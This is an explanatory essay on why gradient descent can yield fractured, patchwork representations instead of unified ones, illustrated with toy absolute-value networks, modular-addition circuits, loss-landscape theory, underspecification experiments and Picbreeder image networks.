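# Why gradient descent can settle for a patchwork of local solutions instead of a unified representation

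## What a patchwork solution is and what a unified one is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function reproduces a set of examples, and very different settings can reproduce the same examples equally well. In a patchwork solution, the network uses separate machinery for different portions of the inputs, although the same machinery would work for all of them. A unified solution has that machinery once and uses it for every input. Someone who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell which kind of network produced them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference still affects how a network copes with inputs that its examples hardly cover, and how easily it learns something further.

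### Basic terms

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit (or neuron) influences another. Units sit in layers between the input and the output. A common type, the rectifier, adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum z, then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, z). The values these units take for a given input form that input's hidden representation.

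Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. When the output is a single number, the residual is the difference between that output and the target, and a common loss is the average squared residual over all training examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. With a squared loss, each example affects the step in proportion to its residual, so an example that the network already fits exactly has no effect. When the network has to choose among several answers, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each one, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Generalisation is success on examples left out of training.

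Much of the evidence on patchwork and unified solutions comes from the modular arithmetic task. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. With n = 12, this works like a clock face, where 10 + 5 gives 3. In the main experiment of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used n = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had 113 logits, one for each possible remainder. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced such tasks to study delayed generalisation and presented each number as an abstract symbol. The input doesn't show that 7 is next to 8, so the network cannot fill the gaps by interpolating between neighbours.

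### One target, two networks

Suppose a target depends on a number x only through its absolute value |x|, so −3 and 3 always have the same answer. We can write the target as g(|x|), where g is a bent curve that a network needs 20 rectifiers to draw. Each rectifier adds one bend at a threshold b, where the slope changes by a.

A patchwork solution fits each half of the curve separately. Twenty units of the form max(0, x − b) respond only when x is positive and produce the right half. Another twenty, of the form max(0, −x − b), respond only when x is negative and produce the left half. This takes 40 units in total, and the two sets have matching parameters only because training fitted each set to the examples on its own side.

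A unified solution first computes |x| with two rectifiers, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). It then feeds the result into one set of 20 units that draws g, for a total of 22 units. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) uses this standard pair of rectifiers to build efficient deep networks. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the operation as folding, because the absolute value lays one half of the input line on top of the other, and whatever the network computes after the fold applies to both halves.

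If the thresholds and slopes match, the 40-unit network and the 22-unit network give identical outputs for every x, so their loss is the same on any data set. This is the simplest case of a warning recently restated in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), that low loss does not establish that a network has a good representation. The difference between the networks matters when data are scarce on one side. Given a thousand examples with positive x and five with negative x, the patchwork must fit 20 thresholds and 20 slopes for the left half from five examples, while the unified network uses what it learned on the right.

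Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts, and entangled when behaviours that should be independent influence one another. The opposites are unified and factored, respectively. A network can have one fault without the other. The 40-unit network above is fractured but not entangled, because its two halves do not interfere.

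Modular addition has the same two kinds of solution on a larger scale. A network can store a separate response for each training pair, or it can use one procedure for every pair. Nanda and colleagues found such a procedure in their trained network. It places the two numbers, a and b, at angles on a circle, adds the angles, and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. That score is highest when c is the right remainder. The network ran this procedure at five values of w, which form one solution rather than five patches because all five contribute to the answer for every pair, and their sum makes the right answer stand out from the others. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

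### The causal test

The two networks can't be told apart by their outputs, so we have to change the part of each network that handles one half of the curve and check whether the other half changes too. In the 22-unit network, moving one threshold from b = 2 to b = 2.5 changes the curve at both x = 2 and x = −2, but making the same change among the right-hand units of the 40-unit network leaves the left half unchanged. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything an observer records and still behave differently under intervention.

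The change has to hit the part suspected of serving both halves. Even in the unified network, damaging the unit max(0, −x) spoils only the left side, because that unit belongs to the fold and not to the shared curve. The other half also has to change in the matching way. In an entangled network, a change on the right may well disturb the left, but if the disturbance doesn't resemble the original change, it isn't evidence of a shared computation.

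Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber ran a test of this type on addition in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). Their networks received two pairs of two-digit numbers and had to return both sums modulo 100. After training, the researchers froze the weights, searched for a small subset that sufficed for the first sum, and deleted it. In a plain feedforward network, accuracy on the first sum fell to 20% while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. Deleting a single shared adder would have ruined both sums, so the networks had learned addition separately for each pair. The set-up favored this outcome because the two sums had different input and output units and so shared nothing at the start. Csordás and colleagues chose it for that reason, to see whether training would create sharing.

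### What the distinction is not

Memorisation is the extreme case of a patchwork, with one patch per example. The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, calls it "patchwork in its purest form". Most patchworks are less extreme and generalise to some degree. The 40-unit network, for example, handles a new positive x well if it has seen enough positive examples. Good results on held-out data therefore rule out pure memorisation but not a patchwork.

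Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that happens to predict the answer in the training data, such as the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it. Freeborn treats shortcuts as patchwork solutions. They can be, but a network that recognises cows by grass might apply a single grass detector to every picture, which would be a unified solution even though it relies on the wrong cue.

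In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. This makes single neurons hard to interpret, because each helps represent several features. The network can still represent each feature once and reuse it, so superposition does not determine how many copies of a feature the network keeps.

A network can also be modular without being unified. The 40-unit network, for example, has one clean module for each half. Csordás and colleagues distinguish specialisation, in which different functions use different parts, from reuse, in which the same function uses the same part wherever it occurs. The networks they examined tended to specialise but failed to reuse parts.

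Some redundancy is harmless. Suppose a network has two copies of a circuit that computes g, both copies receive |x|, and the network averages their outputs. Deleting one copy and rescaling the other doesn't change the network's output for any input. In a patchwork, the copies handle different inputs, so deleting one leaves the network unable to compute g for some of them.

### Hard cases

Some rules really are piecewise. If income tax is 20% up to 50,000 and 40% on everything above, a network that treats the two bands differently has not learned a patchwork as defined here, because no simpler rule covers both bands. Power and colleagues trained networks on a mathematical counterpart, where all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the answer is x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even. The networks could generalise on this operation too. A good solution would presumably have two branches, and it would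 become a patchwork only if it split one of them again unnecessarily.

Even here it is hard to say how much the branches could share. Power and colleagues point out that division modulo a prime p, leaving out zero, is subtraction modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled, so the two operations are more closely related than they look. Calling a solution a patchwork always requires knowing that a shared computation exists, which someone can prove in arithmetic. If a network that predicts protein structures or the next word of a text learns a collection of separate pieces, training might have missed a shared computation, or there might not be one to find.

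Conversely, a network can look patchy when inspected piece by piece but be orderly as a whole. Rectifier networks are easy to misjudge in this way because each computes a surface made of flat facets. Freeborn uses the image of a geodesic dome to show how a network can match a curved shape without encoding its symmetry. But the facets alone don't show whether a network's solution is patchwork or unified. The 22-unit and 40-unit networks compute the same function and therefore have the same facets, and Montúfar and colleagues showed that deep networks can produce exponentially many linear pieces by reusing a few computations.

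Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, has a unified representation that can look like a patchwork. To break lines in fixed-width text, a model has to track how many characters it has placed since the last break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model's average hidden representations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along one twisting curve, and that a six-dimensional subspace captures 95% of their variation. When they replaced the model's position on that curve with the position for a different count, its line-breaking changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also reports a helix-like curve for character count. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, each active over its own range of counts, such as one for about 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. Listed separately, these features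 look like local patches, but each corresponds to a part of the same curve. The researchers add that their tool for extracting features breaks a model into many small pieces, so some of the apparent patchiness comes from the tool.

Modular addition is a similar case. Earlier researchers had described two distinct circuits for it, nicknamed the clock and the pizza, which could even coexist in one network. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds only to some of the numbers, spaced regularly around the circle, and the answer is the number where the neurons' selections overlap. The neurons together form a single scheme, even though each one is local. However, a sufficiently abstract description can make almost any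 two mechanisms look alike, so the causal test is still needed to tell whether two neurons belong to one computation in the sense that matters here.

### Freeborn's argument

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) named the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, the claim that deep learning systems tend to understand their subjects in a weakly unified way. Freeborn's later paper, in press with the *Proceedings of the Biennial Meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association*, gives the most explicit answer to why a network would end up with 40 units' worth of machinery when 22 would do. It tries to explain the tendency from three premises.

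- **Availability.** A network with enough capacity can fit its data by giving different portions of the input their own resources, and nothing obliges those resources to cohere. Freeborn's evidence is that modern networks can fit completely random labels without error.
- **Discoverability.** Gradient descent proceeds by small adjustments, and small adjustments reach locally adequate solutions before globally unified ones. Noticing that many pieces are instances of one regularity is a harder kind of search.
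- **Stability.** Once a patchwork fits the training data, the loss gives little or no reason to reorganise it.

The |x| example shows all three. The 40-unit solution exists. During training, an example with positive x changes only the right-hand units, because the left-hand ones output zero there, so each half improves independently of the other. When both halves fit, every residual is zero, so the gradient is zero too, and the eighteen surplus units add nothing to the loss.

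The availability premise is a claim about which parameter settings exist, so one construction is enough to prove it for a given network. It does not show that patchworks outnumber unified solutions or that training is more likely to reach them. Discoverability and stability are claims about the course of training, and the argument depends on both. The stability of patchworks would hardly matter if training reached the unified solution first, and an unstable patchwork would only be a stage that networks pass through.

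Freeborn derives from these premises what he calls the conditionality thesis, that unification generally requires something that counteracts them. The first of his two conditions is sustained pressure towards compression, which continues after the network has fitted its data. In the |x| example, a penalty on each unit would favour the solution with 22 units over the one with 40. The second is a simple regularity in the subject matter that the architecture can represent. The symmetry of |x| is such a regularity, but a network with a single hidden layer has no second layer in which to reuse the folded input. Freeborn tentatively adds that how the inputs are encoded may also matter. He takes modular addition with weight decay as a case where the conditions hold. He thinks they fail in language models' arithmetic, where researchers have found narrow heuristics.

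This idea of unification comes from the philosophy of science. Philip Kitcher held that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning, which leaves fewer facts that we have to accept without explanation. Freeborn combines this with Ioannis Votsis's point that evidence for one part of a unified hypothesis supports the other parts. An example at x = 3 is evidence about x = −3 in the 22-unit network but not in the 40-unit network.

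Freeborn presents this as a tendency, not a law, and he allows that a collection of local computations can track real structure if the pieces fit together coherently. His premise about stability has the most obvious problem. He cites Power and colleagues for the claim that a network without weight decay stays in its memorising state indefinitely. But according to their appendix, their best-known run used no weight decay, and that network did generalise, long after it had fitted its training data.

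## Why many different solutions reach the same low loss

Availability is the easiest of Freeborn's three premises to support, because a large network nearly always has many settings that fit its training data. But much of the variation among these settings is unrelated to patchworks, so we can't conclude much from the number of solutions until we know how they differ.

### Three ways in which solutions differ

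Some solutions differ only in how their hidden units are ordered or scaled. If we swap two hidden units in the 40-unit network for g(|x|), together with all their connections, the output stays the same for every x. Forty units have 40! possible orders, about 8 × 10^47. The output also stays the same if we double a rectifier's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, since max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z). These copies don't matter here, because reordering or rescaling the units doesn't turn a patchwork into a unified representation.

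Other solutions compute the same function in different ways, as the 22-unit and 40-unit networks do. The definition of a patchwork depends on this difference.

Solutions can also agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment with modular addition, the training set left out about 8,940 pairs of numbers, and each of these could have any of 113 answers. More than 10^18,000 functions therefore fit the training pairs, and only one of those functions is modular addition.

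A patchwork tends to differ from a unified solution in both its computation and its behaviour on new inputs. For example, the two halves of the 40-unit network match only if both sides have plenty of data. But different behaviour on new inputs doesn't prove that a solution is a patchwork, because two unified solutions that rely on different cues will also disagree on some inputs.

### The zero-loss set

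A simple case is a network with two weights, w and v, whose output is wvx. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, every solution satisfies wv = 1. These solutions form a curve in the plane of possible weights, because the training example places one constraint on two weights.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that, in general, the zero-loss set of a network with n parameters and d training examples has dimension n − d, because each example imposes one equation on the parameters. If the network has ℓ outputs, each example imposes ℓ equations and the dimension is n − ℓd.

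The theorem assumes a loss such as the squared error, distinct inputs and more parameters than examples. The output must also vary smoothly with the parameters, which excludes exact rectifiers because they have a corner at zero. The result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. In the two-weight network, the solutions for a target of 0 satisfy wv = 0 and form two crossing lines instead of a smooth curve, but changing the target to 0.001 gives a smooth curve.

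The theorem also allows the zero-loss set to be empty. Cooper ruled this out for networks that use smoothed rectifiers and have at least as many units in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), conjectures that much narrower networks also have solutions. Real networks usually lie in this narrower range, where mathematicians know less about the loss.

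A network with one input, hidden layers of 2 and 60 units, and one output has enough room for both solutions to the |x| problem. Its first hidden layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The unified solution needs 20 second-layer units that each take both values as input, while the patchwork needs 40 that each take only one. The three layers of connections have 4, 180 and 61 parameters, including biases, for a total of 245. With 50 training examples and smoothed units, the zero-loss set has 195 dimensions. At a typical point on this set, the loss curves upwards in 50 directions and is flat to second order in the other 195.

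With exact rectifiers, 62 of those dimensions would be rescalings, one for each hidden unit, leaving 133 dimensions of other variation. We can't tell from this count how much of that variation consists of patchworks, because it measures how freely the parameters can move, not what the network computes as they move.

When a network chooses among several answers, as in modular addition, the usual classification loss keeps falling as the logits grow but never reaches zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) excludes classification problems that a network can solve perfectly on its training data, because without weight decay the weights then grow without limit. Such problems have a region of very low loss but, strictly, no zero-loss set.

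### Fitting labels that have no pattern

Cooper proves that solutions exist by constructing one. The construction reduces each input to a single number, sorts the examples by that number and places the threshold of one rectifier unit just before each example. A unit has no effect on examples below its threshold, so we can choose the outgoing weights one at a time, in sorted order, using each new weight to correct the error at the next example.

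Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 5, 0 and 4. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, outgoing weights of 10, −30 and 48 fit all three examples exactly. If the targets are instead 2, 4 and 6, simply doubling the input would fit them, but the recipe still uses one unit per example, with weights of 4, −4 and 4. These weights also fit the examples, but the network outputs 10 at x = 4, where doubling would give 8.

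This shows that such a solution exists for any network wide enough to hold the construction. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar construction, in which a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples. Here d is the number of values in each input.

Their experiment showed that ordinary training can also find fits to arbitrary labels. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. With the same training settings, an Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance. On ImageNet, with over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random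 labels. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

The experiment undermined a popular explanation of why large networks generalise, which is that they can effectively represent only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, if this were true, the networks should have failed to fit random labels and had a high training error.

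The result supports Freeborn's premise. Random labels contain no general rule, so a network that fits them must have memorised at least most of them, and a network that can memorise random labels has the capacity to memorise the true ones. But the same Inception network, trained on the true labels without weight decay or altered copies of the images, reached 85.75% accuracy on test images. Training therefore did not produce pure memorisation, even though the network had the capacity for it.

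Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had evidently learned something general from the correct labels and memorised the random ones, so a single network can contain both general and memorised responses.

### Equal scores on held-out data

A good score on unseen examples often doesn't narrow the choice to solutions that behave alike. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

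A standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D illustrates the problem. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. These two settings fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population infected at one time peaks at about 30% with the first and below 5% with the second.

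D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random elements of training. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

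Pixelation lowered the average by 56 points, and the 50 copies differed by only a few points, so most of the damage was common to all of them. Underspecification explains the differences between the copies but not the drop they shared. If the only problem had been that the training data favoured an unsuitable cue, all the copies should have failed to about the same degree.

Even on ordinary images, pairs of copies gave different answers to an average of 16% of the ImageNet test set, despite their nearly equal scores. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51% of the images.

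The researchers found a similar result with language models. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, on general text and then trained each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 resulting models correlated closely with human judgments, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

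These experiments measured the networks' behaviour, not their internal structure, so we can't tell from them how many of the 50 copies were patchworks. A different seed might produce a different patchwork, or a unified solution that relies on a different cue. Underspecification makes the possibility of patchworks more serious because a held-out test may not reveal one.

### Low-loss paths between networks

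The zero-loss set could in principle consist of separate regions, each with its own type of solution. Researchers studying mode connectivity look for paths between them. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes mode connectivity methods as constructing curves, or larger low-dimensional families, that connect several high-performing solutions.

The loss can rise along a straight line between two solutions simply because their units are in a different order. For example, a network can compute |x| using two units with incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between these two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x, even though both original networks compute |x| exactly.

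With one spare unit there is a route that avoids the problem. The steps are as follows.

1. Give the spare unit an incoming weight of 1 while its outgoing weight is still zero. The output doesn't change.
2. Gradually move the outgoing weight of the first unit to the spare one. Both units compute max(0, x), so the total stays the same.
3. The first unit now has no effect. Change its incoming weight to −1 and move the second unit's outgoing weight to it in the same way.
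4. Change the second unit's incoming weight to 1 and move the spare unit's outgoing weight to it.

The two units have now swapped places while the error stayed at zero. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies this effect in networks with more units than they need. If the smallest network that can reach zero loss is unique apart from the order of its units, the zero-loss set of a wider network consists of flat pieces, and the paper shows how the extra units connect these pieces.

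A low-loss path between two solutions shows that they are not isolated from each other. But a researcher constructs the path knowing both ends in advance, and gradient descent might never follow it. The path also doesn't show that the two networks work the same way. They did in the swap above, because one was a relabelled copy of the other, but a path can also join a patchwork to a unified solution.

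### A blend of two circuits

The 245-parameter network has enough units to hold both solutions to the |x| problem at once. Let circuit A be the unified solution, with 20 second-layer units, and circuit B the patchwork, with the other 40. If we multiply A's outgoing weights by α and B's by 1 − α, the output of the network is

αA + (1 − α)B.

Both circuits fit the training data, so on a training example with target y the output is αy + (1 − α)y = y. The residual is zero for every α, so the training loss is the same from the pure patchwork at α = 0 to the pure unified solution at α = 1. The loss is also the same outside this range. At α = 2, for example, the output is 2A − B, which still equals y on every training example.

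The blends differ on new inputs. Suppose the training data contain few negative numbers, and at some unseen negative x the right value is 10, A gives 10 and B gives 4. The blend gives 4 + 6α, so its squared error is 36(1 − α)². The test error depends strongly on α, but the training loss has no gradient along it. The blends also differ in parameter norm, which matters once training includes weight decay.

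Intermediate values of α complicate the causal test. At α = 0.5, moving a threshold in A changes both halves of the curve, but only half as much as in the pure unified solution. Moving a threshold in B changes only one half. So a network can be partly unified, and intervening on a single unit may reveal only one of the two circuits.

In classification, the blend applies to logits. If A and B both give the right answer the highest logit on a training example, so does any blend with α between 0 and 1. The loss may still vary with α, because A and B can be right by different margins. It stays exactly constant only if their logits on the training examples match. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses a similar division for modular addition, hypothesising that only two families of circuits matter for the loss, one that generalises and one that memorises.

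### How networks add on a circle

Modular addition also has several generalising solutions. The rotation-based algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is easiest to follow on a clock face with n = 12, where each hour is a 30° rotation. To add 10 and 5, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.5).
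2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0, 1), the point at 90°.
3. Compare this point with the position of every possible answer c by multiplying the two cosines, multiplying the two sines and adding the products. This gives cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The score is 1 for c = 3 and 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4.

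With n = 113 the steps are much smaller, and the wrong answers next to the right one would score 0.998. The network's five values of w prevent this near-tie, because each gives a circle with a different step. On the circle with frequency k, each step is k/113 of a full turn, so consecutive numbers can lie far apart. The main network's frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

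This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that most of what the formula left out was noise.

In the second step of the algorithm, the network must multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Nanda and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its attention mechanism sets how much each position in the input contributes, which makes multiplication possible. To see what happens without this mechanism, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one transformer with normal attention and another in which every position always contributed equally, both with n = 59.

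The normal transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other used what they call the pizza. It also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, as if the lines cut a pizza into slices. On the clock face, 10 + 5 and 2 + 1 both give 3. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225° and that of 2 and 1 at 45°, which are opposite ends of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 90°, the position of 3. A network can double the angle approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and rectifiers easily produce absolute values. The resulting logit is

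|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes the pizza's score depend on how far apart the two numbers are, which is the pizza's weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 5 is only 0.26 from the centre, against 0.97 for 2 and 1, so its signal is weaker. The pairs 10 and 4 and 9 and 3 have different answers, but the numbers in each pair are directly opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the centre.

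Several circles with different step sizes make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The clock network reached 100% with only its three main circles.

The circles in the pizza algorithm are closer to redundant copies that compensate for each other's errors than to separate solutions for separate inputs. They look a little like a patchwork because each works well for some pairs and badly for others, but each applies the same rule to every pair, and only the strength of its signal varies.

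Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two extremes by varying how much of the normal attention each network kept. The more it kept, the more likely it was to use the clock rather than the pizza. Some networks may combine the two, with certain circles working like a clock and others like a pizza. But only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs arranged their input representations in circles, by the researchers' strict criterion. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse in detail.

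### How many solutions are really different?

McCracken and colleagues count the clock and the pizza as one algorithm and base their description on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one modular sum with several smaller ones. For example, we can add 10 and 5 modulo 12 by adding them modulo 3 and modulo 4. The results are 0 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4 is 3.

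The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but networks also learn addition modulo primes. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version of the theorem. When the modulus is 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 6. When the modulus is 67, which is prime, a neuron of the same frequency responds similarly but not identically to these numbers.

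The approximate version needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound on how many randomly chosen ones are enough. For n = 113, four frequencies have at least an even chance of separating the right answer from every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 1,000,000, twelve are enough. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with n for clocks, pizzas and plain feedforward networks, except for a feedforward network with one hidden layer and fixed input codes, which used all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its input codes reduced the number sharply, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

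To test their description, they replaced the responses of first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves, and the networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of deeper transformers required more complicated waves. Because they analyzed neurons, their analysis may also cover some of the networks whose input representations did not form circles. The extension to other mathematical groups is still a conjecture.

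The number of different solutions depends on the level of description. There is a continuum of solutions at the level of weights, at least clocks, pizzas and mixtures of them at the level of circuits, and perhaps just one at McCracken's more abstract level. A solution is unified rather than a patchwork if one computation serves all input pairs, which is true of both clocks and pizzas. Their variety shows that a task can have many unified solutions, but it isn't evidence that patchworks are common.

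The choice of mathematical tools can also make solutions look more different than they are. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messier algorithm than those trained on addition, one that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to a method of analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, we can write every number except 0 as a power of 3, so that 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. We can then multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves the correct remainder of 5. Once we relabel the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. No relabelling would turn a table of memorised pairs into such a rule, because we could change the answer to one pair without affecting the others.

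## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

Outside arithmetic, we rarely have a unified solution to compare a trained network with. To make such a comparison, Kumar and colleagues took three images that visitors to a website had bred years earlier, each drawn by a small neural network with an orderly internal structure. They then trained new networks by gradient descent to draw the same images. For each image, this gave them two networks with nearly identical outputs whose internal structures they could compare.

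### Networks that draw pictures

The networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. Each one draws a single picture, one pixel at a time, by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), the scaled distance from the centre d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness.

The units in a CPPN use several functions, including sine, cosine and a bell curve, 2e^(−z²) − 1. The bell curve makes symmetric pictures easy to produce. A unit that applies it to x returns 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so it folds the picture down the middle, much as the absolute value folded the line in the |x| example. Anything later units compute from only this unit and y will be the same on the left and the right.

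Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so we can display its values as a picture. The picture shows what the unit does across the whole range of inputs, which is impossible to show for a unit in a language model.

### How Picbreeder users evolved the skull

The website, Picbreeder, showed a visitor 15 images. The visitor picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the parents' networks to produce the next 15. NEAT changes weights at random and adds units and connections, so networks that start small grow over the generations. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

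Picbreeder had no target image, so visitors followed whatever looked interesting. Someone whose image of an egg began to resemble a teapot could pursue the teapot instead. Most CPPNs draw shapeless blobs, but visitors discovered thousands of recognisable images this way. Kumar and colleagues used a skull as their main example and also used a butterfly and an apple.

### Giving both methods the same architecture

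NEAT produces irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network's wiring random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck on a poor picture. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one, a step they call layerization.

The conversion sorts the units into layers so that each unit comes after the ones it depends on. If a unit in layer 7 uses a value from layer 2, extra units in layers 3 to 6 pass that value along unchanged. Every unit then connects to every unit in the next layer, and connections that the evolved network lacked have weight zero. The converted network performs the same computation as the original.

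The researchers kept this architecture, including each unit's function, but replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network to reproduce the skull. We know the architecture can hold an orderly solution because the evolved weights are one.

The two methods still started from different points, even though they shared an architecture. With the evolved weights, many connections are switched off and the extra units only copy values, whereas with random weights all the connections are active and the extra units become spare capacity. That capacity may explain why gradient descent could fit the skull in the layered network after failing with the original wiring, but it also gave training many more ways to build a patchwork.

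Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels and a squared loss. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, was 0.003 for the skull and butterfly and 0.0003 for the apple. The paper's training details include no weight decay or other regularisation, which would have added pressure towards simpler solutions. The experiment therefore seems to lack sustained pressure towards compression, the first of Freeborn's conditions for unification, and it doesn't show what such pressure would have done.

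Kumar and colleagues doubt that compression alone would be enough. They argue that the most compact network for a single skull might still have no way to open the mouth without changing something else.

### Inside the two skulls

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other units repeat patterns from earlier layers.

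The trained network shows no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. It contains far more distinct patterns, many of them fine ripples that look nothing like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call it a "disorganized patchwork".

They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened. Another made the skull wink, which broke the symmetry but left the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry in a disorderly way. The researchers picked examples that showed each network at its best but tried to keep them representative, and they published the full set.

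The evolved network passes this version of the causal test, because a change usually has matching effects on both sides of the skull. The trained network fails it, but it doesn't behave like the 40-unit network for g(|x|) either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it has a pathway for each side, and they call it both fractured and entangled because the two pathways are uncorrelated but still interfere with each other.

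The evidence is more direct for entanglement than for two pathways. Establishing the pathways would require a deletion test like the one Csordás and colleagues ran on their two sums, and Kumar and colleagues did not attempt one.

### Other pictures, other units, other bases

The butterfly gave much the same result as the skull. Its evolved network became symmetric in the early layers, while the trained one encoded the left and right wings separately.

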